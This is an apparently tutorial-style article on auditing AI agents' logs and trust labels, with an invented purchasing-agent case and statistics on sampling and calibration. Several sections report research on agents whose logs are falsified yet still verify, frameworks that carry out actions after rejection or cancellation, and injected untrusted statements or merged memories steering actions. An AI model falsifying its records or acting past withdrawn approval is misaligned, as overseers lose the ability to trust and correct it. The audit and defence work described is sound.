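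Having another model review the log doesn't solve this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the logs of coding agents and asked what had happened and what each answer rested on. The models named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their cited evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The company can still save the agent's reasons, since they may suggest where to look, but it should mark them as declared.

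### Chaining the entries

Someone with access to the log could change "refused" to "allowed", or delete an embarrassing entry. A hash chain makes such changes visible. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry number $n$ is

$$h_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{n-1} \,\|\, n \,\|\, r_n)$$

where $r_n$ is the content of the entry, $\|$ means joining texts end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The procedure is as follows.

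1. The program writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It adds the previous entry's hash and the new entry's number, then computes the new hash. The first entry has no predecessor and uses a fixed value, which is "GENESIS" in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026).
3. It stores the new hash with the entry.
4. To verify the log, another program repeats the calculation from the first entry and reports the first mismatch.
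5. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash and the number of entries to another party, such as its outside auditor.

If someone changes entry 20,418, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 20,419. But a person with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash so that the altered chain verifies, and then only the auditor's copy would reveal the change. The auditor also needs the count because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

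Between deposits, someone can still rewrite the newest entries, up to an hour's worth if the company sends a hash every hour. A deposit also helps to date entries, since any entry it covers must have existed when the auditor received the hash. Without a deposit, the time comes only from the company's own clock. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) accordingly describes the time in its minimal record as "locally asserted".

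### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects a log entry only after the program has written it. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding agent, by making it falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs also lose entries without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a reply contains three, the program rejects it and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified program, 19 logs were missing replies for this or a similar reason. A trust log is meant to explain refusals, and one with the same flaw would omit some of them.

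Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They propose a second record, written outside the agent's program, of everything that passes between the program and the model, every process the program starts and every file it changes. Checking each record against the other reveals missing and invented entries. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers tested short coding tasks and assumed an honest operator, although for some runs they also confirmed the second record against the model provider's copies.

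The purchasing company's bank keeps a second record of payments. If a payment on the bank statement has no matching entry in the log, the log is incomplete. Refused payments do not appear on the statement, so to check those entries the company would need a separate record of the tool calls the model requested.

Zhao proves that signing or chaining an agent's own log cannot show that the log includes every action. A second record also cannot show that a label was right. If the company mistakenly marked the email as trusted, both records would contain the mistake, and someone would have to find it in an audit.

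### The Auditable Agents proposals

Nian and colleagues argue that companies have to design agents for later review, because nobody can add a field to an entry after the event. They require the record to show what the agent did, the context in which it acted, whether it followed the policy and who was responsible. The record also needs protection against changes. Context includes failed attempts. If a policy check blocks an email and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it, a reviewer who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule.

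One ranking of protection for trust records has four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The order is sensible for protecting against later changes to a record, but it can give too much confidence in signed records, because a program can put a valid signature on its own false entry.

Three sets of results support the proposals. The first is from a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are weaknesses in the code, so they are only indirect evidence of the quality of the projects' logs.

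The second is more useful to a company deciding whether trust records would slow its system too much. A program called Aegis checked each tool call before the call ran and wrote a signed, chained entry. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The third concerns missing logs. Nian and colleagues had each agent in a group leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, then used the patterns to identify which agent had written each part of a shared text. They attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens correctly. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method works only if the patterns are in place before the text is written, and it can't restore a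 lost label or policy version.

The researchers built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a deployed system. The timing result is convincing evidence that writing the records takes little time, but no one has tested whether the records would settle a real dispute.

They also propose an Auditability Card, a short public statement of which actions, phases and policies a system's records cover, how far the records trace responsibility, and what protects them. Its last question is what happens when logs are missing. For payments, the purchasing company could answer that it would use the bank's statements and the stored emails.

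### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

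These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. In late September 2026, the two relevant logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting final approval.

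The Act would normally treat a system that scores job applicants' CVs as high-risk. It probably wouldn't treat an agent that pays for office chairs that way, so the company using the agent has little legal reason under the Act to keep trust records. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for. It specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where it lists the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

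The rules for recorders in automated vehicles are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lists the events a car must store, including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must include the time and, where relevant, a reason, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version. This information helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

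But the list doesn't include the trust a car placed in an outside message. If a car pulled out because a roadside unit had failed to report a cyclist, the recorder could show that the system was driving, but not the unit's reliability score at that moment. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey that includes autonomous vehicles, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) consider tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and documented memory updates necessary for accountability. A record of message scores would fit with these.

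### Storage, privacy and retention

Trust records take up little space if each entry contains a hash and a pointer to the stored input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures of about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per chained entry. Even at 2,000 bytes each, 10,000 entries a day would fill about 7.3 gigabytes a year.

Searching the entries takes more planning. At 50,000 entries, or five days' worth, the two kinds of query tested in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* took 164 and 676 milliseconds. If the time grew in proportion to the log, the same queries over a full year would take about 12 and 49 seconds, so the company would want an index. A second record that stores full content takes more space. The one Dai and colleagues built was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough.

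Privacy is harder to protect because the stored emails contain personal data and entries in an append-only log can't be deleted. The design in *aiAuthZ* computes each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, but leaves out the encrypted content itself. The company can then erase the content after a set period, log the erasure as its own entry, and still verify the chain.

Hashing alone doesn't hide a short value. A ten-digit account number has 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that tried 10 million a second would find the one that produced a given hash within 17 minutes. The program should add a long random value to the number before hashing it, store the random value with the content, and erase both together.

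After the company deletes the supplier's email, the record still shows that the payment policy blocked a payment on 3 March, but nobody can confirm that the account number came from that email. The company should therefore keep the inputs behind a payment for as long as someone could dispute the payment. It can delete an unrelated newsletter much sooner.

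## Checking that levels were assigned correctly and obeyed

The trust record explains one refused payment. An auditor has to establish, for a whole month of inputs, whether each had the right level and whether the system obeyed it. A sensible order of work is:

1. Compare the log with an independent list of inputs, to find inputs without a label.
2. Draw a sample of trust records, trace each input to its source and apply the written rule again.
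3. Count the labels that were too high separately from those that were too low.
4. Ask whether the rule itself was sound.
5. Run the policy checks again from stored data, and compare their outcomes with what actually happened.
6. Test how the agent behaves when only the source of a statement changes.

The auditor should check that the log covers every channel before sampling it, because sampling is of little use if a whole channel is missing. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on whether a system followed a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. The auditor should report the third verdict separately, since counting it as compliance would reward a company for keeping poor records.

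### Inputs that never got a label

An agent's own log can't show what it omits, so the auditor needs independent records that would show any violation, as Zhao argues.

For the purchasing agent, the independent list could combine the mail server's delivery log, the database's query log and the carrier's own list of notices. Suppose the mail server delivered 6,212 emails to the agent in March, but the trust log has arrival entries for only 6,180. Of the 32 missing emails, 5 arrived during a restart and 27 are calendar invitations, which a separate program puts straight into the prompt. The invitations are the more serious problem, because anyone can send one and the labelling program never handled them.

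Some gaps are harder to see because a default value fills them. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a test program stored the last option on its list, such as "investigate", whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer. The records don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. In a trust log, "untrusted" may mean either that a specific rule assigned that label or that none applied and the default was used. If many entries cite only the default rule, someone has probably connected a channel without listing it.

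Existing agent logs often lack the fields needed for these checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that ran stored logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the program could only flag types of action that looked risky. An auditor could not tell from such a log whether a rule such as "no payment before approval" had been followed.

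### Drawing the sample

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items in a group to evaluate some characteristic of the whole group. Here the group is the month's labelled inputs, and the characteristic is the share with a wrong label. The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious emails would reveal little about the other inputs.

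If a share $p$ of a large group has wrong labels, a random sample of $n$ misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label, an auditor needs a random sample of 59 records if 5% of labels are wrong, or 299 if 1% are. But an attacker may need only one mislabelled email, so the auditor should also examine every input that led to a payment or another consequential action.

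For each record, the auditor opens the stored copy, verifies its hash and works out who could have written the text. This is quick for an email but takes longer for a stored note, which may combine several earlier notes and easily lose their labels when they are merged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops its source's limits on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed the collapse.

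The auditor shouldn't rely on source details inside the text. In the study of stored logs, one planted line caused a simple provenance check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this weakness.

The auditor then applies the version of the rule in force on that day without looking at the recorded label, because someone who has already seen "trusted" will tend to find reasons for it.

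### Too high and too low

Suppose the company labelled 9,000 inputs in March and the auditor draws 300 at random:

| | Rule gives "trusted" | Rule gives "untrusted" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as trusted | 118 | 4 |
| Recorded as untrusted | 21 | 157 |

The overall error rate is 25 in 300, or 8.3%, which combines two very different problems. Four of the 161 inputs that should have been untrusted (2.5%) were labeled too high, and any of them could have let a stranger influence a payment. Another 21 of the 139 that should have been trusted (15.1%) were labeled too low, which only wasted staff time. If next month's counts were 1 and 30, the overall error rate would rise even though the company would be safer.

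Four errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with a true error rate between about 0.4% and 3.4%, or roughly 30 to 300 of the month's inputs. All four errors involve stored notes that the agent had merged, so the auditor can search for every merged note instead of drawing a larger sample.

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of different errors in the settings. DelegateGuard gives each agent a permission that lists a purpose, data labels, operations and destinations. An agent that passes on a subtask can't grant more access than it has, and a program outside the model checks every action. A trusted component called the adapter writes the first permission based on the user's task.

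The researchers left the checking program unchanged and tried eleven settings for the adapter. With each setting, they replayed 45 attacks and 45 harmless tasks from five kinds of office work.

| Adapter's setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| Missing labels | 0 | 0 |
| Missing labels and the extra destination | 30 | 0 |
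| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label that the permission doesn't cover | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label that the permission does cover | 0 | 0 |
| No permission to send | 0 | 45 |
| Extra labels, an extra operation or deeper delegation (three settings) | 0 | 0 |

The extra destination was a web address that someone might add for convenience. With it in place, the program correctly enforced a bad permission. The 15 attacks that still failed were attempts to use a permission after the user had cancelled the task.

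Missing labels did no harm here because the attacks sent data to a destination that the permission already excluded. Missing labels could do harm if the permitted destination were public. In another of the researchers' tests, secrets leaked through a permitted public code-review comment, in some cases after the agent had declared that the data carried no label.

Users would have complained within a day about the errors that failed safely, because those errors blocked every harmless task. The extra destination didn't block any harmless tasks, so an auditor who waits for complaints will hear mostly about labels that are too low.

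### When auditors disagree

The counts above assume that the auditor's label is right. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how closely careful people agree on labels. They needed the labels for an experiment on agents' behaviour, in which each task has eight pieces of context and three decisions: which tool to call and which values to give two of its arguments.

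Each piece of context gets a separate label for each decision. It is "valid" if its source is authorised and supports the decision, and "invalid" if its source is unauthorised and offers a competing answer. A further label excludes ambiguous material, and all other context is "neutral". For example, an old email address is neutral for the decision to send an email but invalid for the choice of recipient.

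The researchers labelled everything themselves. Three outside PhD-level annotators then relabelled the context for 300 decisions, assigning 2,400 labels each. They had the written guide but saw neither the original labels nor each other's. All three agreed on 1,611 of the 2,400 labels (67.1%), only two agreed on 783, and all three differed on 6.

People who label at random also agree sometimes. Kappa corrects for this:

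$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs, and $P_e$ is the share expected if the annotators had used each label just as often but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is the version for three or more people. When all three agree, all three possible pairs agree, and when they split two to one, one pair in three does. So

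$$P_o = \frac{1611 + 783/3}{2400} = 0.78$$

Liao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.608, which implies a chance agreement ($P_e$) of about 0.44. The annotators' agreement was about 61% of the way from chance to perfect.

Reducing the four labels to "invalid" and "not invalid" raised the unanimous share to 0.854 but kappa only to 0.626. Most context isn't invalid, so annotators would often agree on "not invalid" by chance. An audit report should therefore give kappa as well as raw agreement.

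A pair of annotators disagreed on about 22% of labels, and the annotators' consensus differed from the researchers' own labels in 21.1% of cases. So if an audit finds 8.3% of labels wrong, those errors may come from unclear rules as much as from faulty software.

Agreement on labels is higher when the question is simpler. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a language model and human annotators assigned integrity labels to tools from their descriptions, with a kappa of 0.92. The labels could still be wrong, since a false description would have misled both. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), Adeniji and Shilpika had people review automated labels on agents' logs. Kappa was only 0.29 for labels on whether an agent had verified a tool's result.

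Two auditors should label part of the sample independently. If their disagreements cluster in one channel, the company should rewrite the rule for that channel before blaming the software.

### Was the rule sound?

If a rule is bad, an auditor who applies it correctly will get the same wrong label as the program. For part of the sample, the auditor should therefore ignore the rule and find out who wrote the text. GitHub's rule for private repositories would fail this test wherever a developer had copied in a stranger's documentation.

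Some written rules also have no code to enforce them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, which found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control. Nothing forces the agent to follow such a rule. The auditor should ask to see the code that enforces each rule in the company's policy.

### Replaying the policy checks

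A good trust record lets the auditor replay a policy check, that is, run it again without the model. *Faramesh* writes the decision as

$$d = \mathrm{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

where $A$ is the proposed action in a fixed format, $P$ is the policy version and $S$ is the relevant state, such as the list of purchasing staff. For the refusal on 3 March, the auditor loads version 7 of the payment policy with that day's data and should get "refuse" again. If the result is "allow", either the stored data is incomplete or altered, or some other program made the original decision.

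The auditor can also change one input at a time. Running the March payments through version 8 of the policy shows which ones it would have stopped. Giving the four merged notes their correct label and rerunning every check they affected shows whether the errors changed any outcome. Rerunning the checks can't show what the model would have drafted without the notes. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares protections similarly. It holds one request from the model fixed while changing the protection, so chance differences between model runs don't affect the comparison.

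How the company stores the data matters too. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports on 44 runs of agents that develop trading strategies, audited by a language model with a fixed number of lookups. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the model found all the evidence requested, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. A person with more time might have found more, but few auditors have unlimited time. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, more time would not have helped, because the program had rewritten some logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty.

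### Did the refusal stop the action?

A successful replay shows that the check reached the right decision. *Faramesh* logs only decisions, so its log can't show whether the rest of the system obeyed them.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether approval decisions were obeyed in public workflows for n8n, a program that automates office tasks. They ran each workflow once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", kept everything else the same and checked whether the protected action happened. Of 59 comparable workflows, 4 carried out the action after "Reject". Three sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post without checking which answer was given. The fourth entered its rejection branch and then set the status to "Approved". All four had passed a check that an approval step was present.

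The true rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 16.2%, and the researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. The result is still a good reason not to accept a diagram of an approval step as evidence.

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after a pause, although it had stored every approval. Agno, another framework, acted on approvals that were no longer valid. In one test, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases with each of three models. In another test, the user withdrew a transfer, but Agno executed it before processing the withdrawal.

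The purchasing company could test its agent with a dummy bank account and three versions of the same invoice. The finance manager approves one, rejects one, and approves the third but cancels it before the payment runs. The agent should pay only the first.

### Changing only the source

Replay does not test the model, which may still rely on sources it should ignore. Liao and colleagues' main experiment tests for this with 450 constructed tasks, each ending in one next action. They wrote 250 of these and adapted 100 retail and airline cases and 100 function-calling examples from existing benchmarks.

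Researchers added one statement to each task and marked it in the prompt as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one, keeping its wording and position the same. Some statements supported the correct action, and others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items" when the user wanted an exchange. The prompt also contained a policy stating which sources could determine the action. Five open-weight models produced 6,750 pairs of answers.

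| Added statement | Answers that changed with the source | Wrong answers, source trusted | Wrong answers, source untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct action | 1.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Competes with it | 5.4% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

Without any added statement, 6.7% of answers were wrong.

A model that respects sources should sometimes change its answer when a competing statement loses its authority, so the 5.4% isn't an error rate. Most of the changes were improvements. When the source became untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to correct and 1.2% went from correct to wrong. The gap between the 6.7% and 9.5% error rates is more worrying, because a model that fully ignored untrusted statements would make no more errors with one than without.

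The researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured the correct answer, even when its final choice didn't change. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token, the score is

$$v = \sum_t \ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

A trusted competing statement lowered this score by 2.079 on average, and an untrusted one by 1.098. So marking the source as untrusted removed only about half of the statement's effect. For a one-token answer, a drop of 1.098 cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

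When statements competed, the source changed 0.8% of the smallest Qwen model's answers and 15.0% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. Removing the written policy from the prompt raised the overall error rate with untrusted competing statements from 9.5% to 14.9%. Almost all of the policy's benefit came from Mistral and Llama, and DeepSeek's error rate was slightly higher with the policy than without it.

A second test looked for dependence on invalid material that is normally hidden when valid evidence is present. Each task had three versions: one with all its context, one with a single valid piece removed, and one with both that piece and all the invalid material removed. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with everything present, wrong when only the valid piece was missing, and right again when the invalid material was also removed. In one case, the user had asked for two bags on a flight,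 but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with all the context, four without the user's request, and two again when the old preference was also removed.

This pattern links the error to the retained unauthorised material as a whole rather than to any one item. The shortened prompts may also have lacked the information needed for a definite answer.

The percentages don't predict how often a working agent will fail. The researchers deliberately mixed authorised and unauthorised context. The source was also only a line of text in the prompt, whereas a real agent receives a tool result or a message with a role. The scoring method needs token probabilities, so the evidence comes almost entirely from open-weight models. A cruder test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave a clear result only for GPT-4o mini.

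A company can easily copy the design, though, using its own model and real channels. The purchasing company could deliver the same change of bank details once through the register and once by email. It could also make the register unavailable and see whether the agent takes the account number from the email instead.

### Right decisions on wrong values

An agent can pass all these tests and still act on false data. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents whose data came from faulty graphics processors that produced wrong numbers without any error message.

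In one experiment, a neural network predicted which of 2,009 compounds would block hERG, a channel in the heart. Blocking this channel makes a drug dangerous. An agent chose the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement and decided which compounds could advance without a test. When the predictions were faulty, one compound's score fell from 0.880 to 0.584, and the agent no longer chose it for measurement. Two compounds labelled as blockers advanced untested.

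In the group of faults that caused most of the changes, the agents followed their decision rule in all 36 runs with a changed decision, but they applied it to wrong numbers. The faults didn't show in the totals either, because the list still contained 351 labelled blockers. Yi and colleagues point out that a record can be complete and still preserve wrong values.

Ordinary checks, such as confirming that stored files were intact and that probabilities lay between 0 and 1, flagged none of 16 faulty sets of predictions. An independent check of the arithmetic flagged all 16 and raised no false alarms in eight runs without faults. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is calling suppliers about their accounts and counting boxes in the warehouse.

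Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it recovered none of 39 changed decisions, because the agent's history still contained the old values. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and supplying correct scores recovered all 39. If purchasing staff correct an account number in the register, they should also restart any conversation in which the agent has read the old one.

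### Finding for the purchasing agent

This invented finding covers March 2026. The auditor wrote it in September, after the supplier had demanded interest for late payment.

The auditor found no payment to an account number supplied by someone outside purchasing, although one policy question cannot be decided. Calendar invitations had no labels, and merged notes had labels that were too high. The company should correct both labeling problems before it lets the agent pay larger invoices.

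| Check | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | 32 of 6,212 emails have no entry, including 27 calendar invitations | Label invitations as untrusted and log emails that arrive during restarts |
| Labels too high | 4 of 161 sampled inputs, all merged notes; a search found 112 such notes, none of which affected a payment | Give each merged note the lowest label among its parts |
| Labels too low | 21 of 139 sampled inputs, all delivery notices sent over the carrier's backup connection | Add the connection to the rule |
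| Agreement | Two auditors agreed on 91 of 100 records (kappa 0.81) and disagreed mostly about forwarded emails | State how the rule treats forwarded text |
| Soundness of the rule | 6 of 40 trusted files contain text by outsiders | Treat folders of copied material as untrusted |
| Replay | 57 of 58 payment decisions give the same outcome; one lacks that day's staff list | Store the staff list with every decision |
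| Effects | The bank made 45 of 46 authorised payments and none of the 12 that the policy or the manager had stopped; a restart lost one approved payment | Make the missing payment and resume approved work after restarts |
| Change of source | An outside email changed the account number in 3 of 100 test drafts; the policy check refused all 3 | Keep the check and repeat the test whenever the model changes |
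| Values | 1 of 30 suppliers called had an outdated account in the register | Correct it and restart conversations that have read it |

The supplier has since shown that its change of bank was genuine. The email of 3 March was still labelled correctly, because anyone could have sent it, and replaying the decision under version 7 of the payment policy again results in a refusal. Someone in purchasing should have phoned the supplier after the refusal, but there is no record of a call, so the delay was the company's own fault.

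## Testing a trust score against what happened

The refusal on 3 March was justified even though the supplier's email turned out to be true. Similarly, a carrier's notice can be wrong even when the carrier's trust score is exactly right. If the score is 0.923, about one notice in 13 should be wrong.

### Justified trust and lucky trust

The company's rule for small invoices requires a carrier to score above 0.857. Compare the carrier that scores 0.923 with the one that scores 0.571 after five notices, and suppose a software fault lets the agent pay on both carriers' notices.

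| | The goods had arrived | The goods had not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported paying (score 0.923) | Justified and right | Justified but unlucky |
| Evidence did not support paying (score 0.571) | Lucky | Unjustified and wrong |

If both scores are accurate and the agent pays 100 invoices on each carrier's notices, about 92 of the justified payments and 57 of the unjustified ones will turn out well. An auditor who investigates only the failures will review about 8 justified payments and 43 unjustified ones, and will miss the roughly 57 unjustified payments that turned out well by luck.

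Knowing how a decision turned out also changes how people judge it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students had all the information the physician had. Of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards, seven showed this bias even though they said outcomes shouldn't count.

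In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't also gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 against 0.96. The study used a single medical story, so the size of the effect may be different for invoices. But auditors are in much the same position as these participants, since they usually see one decision with one known outcome.

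The same bias can affect how people judge refusals. In an experiment with monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people rated a choice lower when they learned that the rejected option would have paid more. An auditor who knows that the supplier did change banks may therefore judge the refusal too harshly.

The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), citing the 1988 study, advises staff who review cases to consider what people knew at the time of a decision. Participants in both experiments were influenced by the outcome despite their good intentions, so a company should go further and hide it. The auditor should learn what happened only after reading the trust record and writing down whether the evidence supported the action.

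Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as a clue when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, but a good trust record makes that clue unnecessary. They also accept that outcomes can correct the probabilities people use over a series of similar decisions. Several hundred notices can show that a score of 0.923 is wrong, while one false notice is almost no evidence about it.

### What 50 notices can show

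The carrier's true accuracy could differ from the 94% in its record. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, using a method that should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ cases is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a carrier that was right 47 times out of 50, the 95% Wald interval runs from 0.874 to 1.006, but accuracy can't exceed 1. For 50 out of 50 the interval has zero width, which would mean that a carrier with a clean record could never make a mistake.

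More data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true value. For an event with a probability of 0.005, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases and only 79.2% of the time with 592. They recommend several alternatives, including one that apparently goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. With $X$ correct reports out of $n$, and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

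$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

For the carrier this gives 0.909 ± 0.071, or 0.838 to 0.979. The lower end is below the 0.857 the company requires for small invoices. With the uniform prior, there is about a 5% chance that the carrier's true accuracy is under that threshold. The upper end is well below 0.9972, the threshold for paying the 18,000 euro invoice when a warehouse check isn't an option. So the record is evidence that the carrier doesn't meet the higher threshold, which is a stronger finding than having too little data to tell.

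The Wilson interval can also be unreliable for sources that are almost always right. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples, when the expected number of errors is about 0.18, the interval contains the true value only 83.8% of the time, because a single error is enough to make it exclude that value. They describe a modified version that corrects this.

### A run without errors

How long a clean record would the carrier need for the large invoice? If its true error rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ independent notices without an error is $(1-q)^n$. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

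$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains this shortcut, the rule of three, to surgeons. It applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

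The invoice needs an accuracy of 18,000/18,050, so the error rate has to be below 1 in 361. The shortcut gives 3 × 361, or 1,083 notices, and the exact formula gives 1,080. At 50 notices a month, that takes almost two years. A carrier that averages one mistake per 1,000 notices is more than accurate enough, but it has only a 34% chance of getting through 1,080 without an error. If the company allows one error, it needs about 1,710 notices for the same confidence.

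The carrier's score would pass 0.9972 much earlier, after 360 correct notices in a row. At that point, with a uniform prior, there is still a 37% chance that the true accuracy is below the threshold. The score is an average over all possible accuracies, and a decision about one payment should normally use that average. An auditor needs the 1,080 notices to state with 95% confidence that the carrier's accuracy meets the threshold.

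Using the cautious figure everywhere can do harm, because overestimating a test's false alarm rate makes a positive result look less serious than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using that figure, and 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

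The purchasing company would make a milder version of this mistake if it used the lower end of the Wilson interval in its rule for small invoices. That value, 0.838, is below the threshold of 0.857, so the agent would stop paying on the carrier's notices. If a correct payment earns 50 euros, a wrong one costs 300, and nobody can check the warehouse, the company would give up an average of 23 euros per notice.

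But a score based on a clean record depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues point out that statisticians use several priors meant to express ignorance, and that these give very different answers when no errors have occurred. The Jeffreys prior adds half a correct and half a wrong report to the record, where the uniform prior adds one of each. The carrier would therefore pass 0.9972 after 180 correct notices under the Jeffreys prior, instead of 360. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge, such as the record of comparable carriers. Requiring 360 notices is safer here, because an 18,000 euro payment shouldn't depend on a choice between two conventions.

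### Comparing scores with results

An auditor can test all the scores together by checking their calibration. Scores are well calibrated if sources scored around 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The auditor groups the notices by the score each had on arrival and compares the group's score with the share that proved correct. In this invented example, the company has checked 200 notices from several carriers:

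| Score on arrival | Notices | Correct | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 5.65 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 47 | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.87 | 10.20 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.55 | 11.20 |

The top two groups are consistent with their scores, but the bottom group is not, because its whole interval is below 0.60. Those carriers may be new, with scores that still come mostly from the prior. If so, the company should give new carriers a lower starting score.

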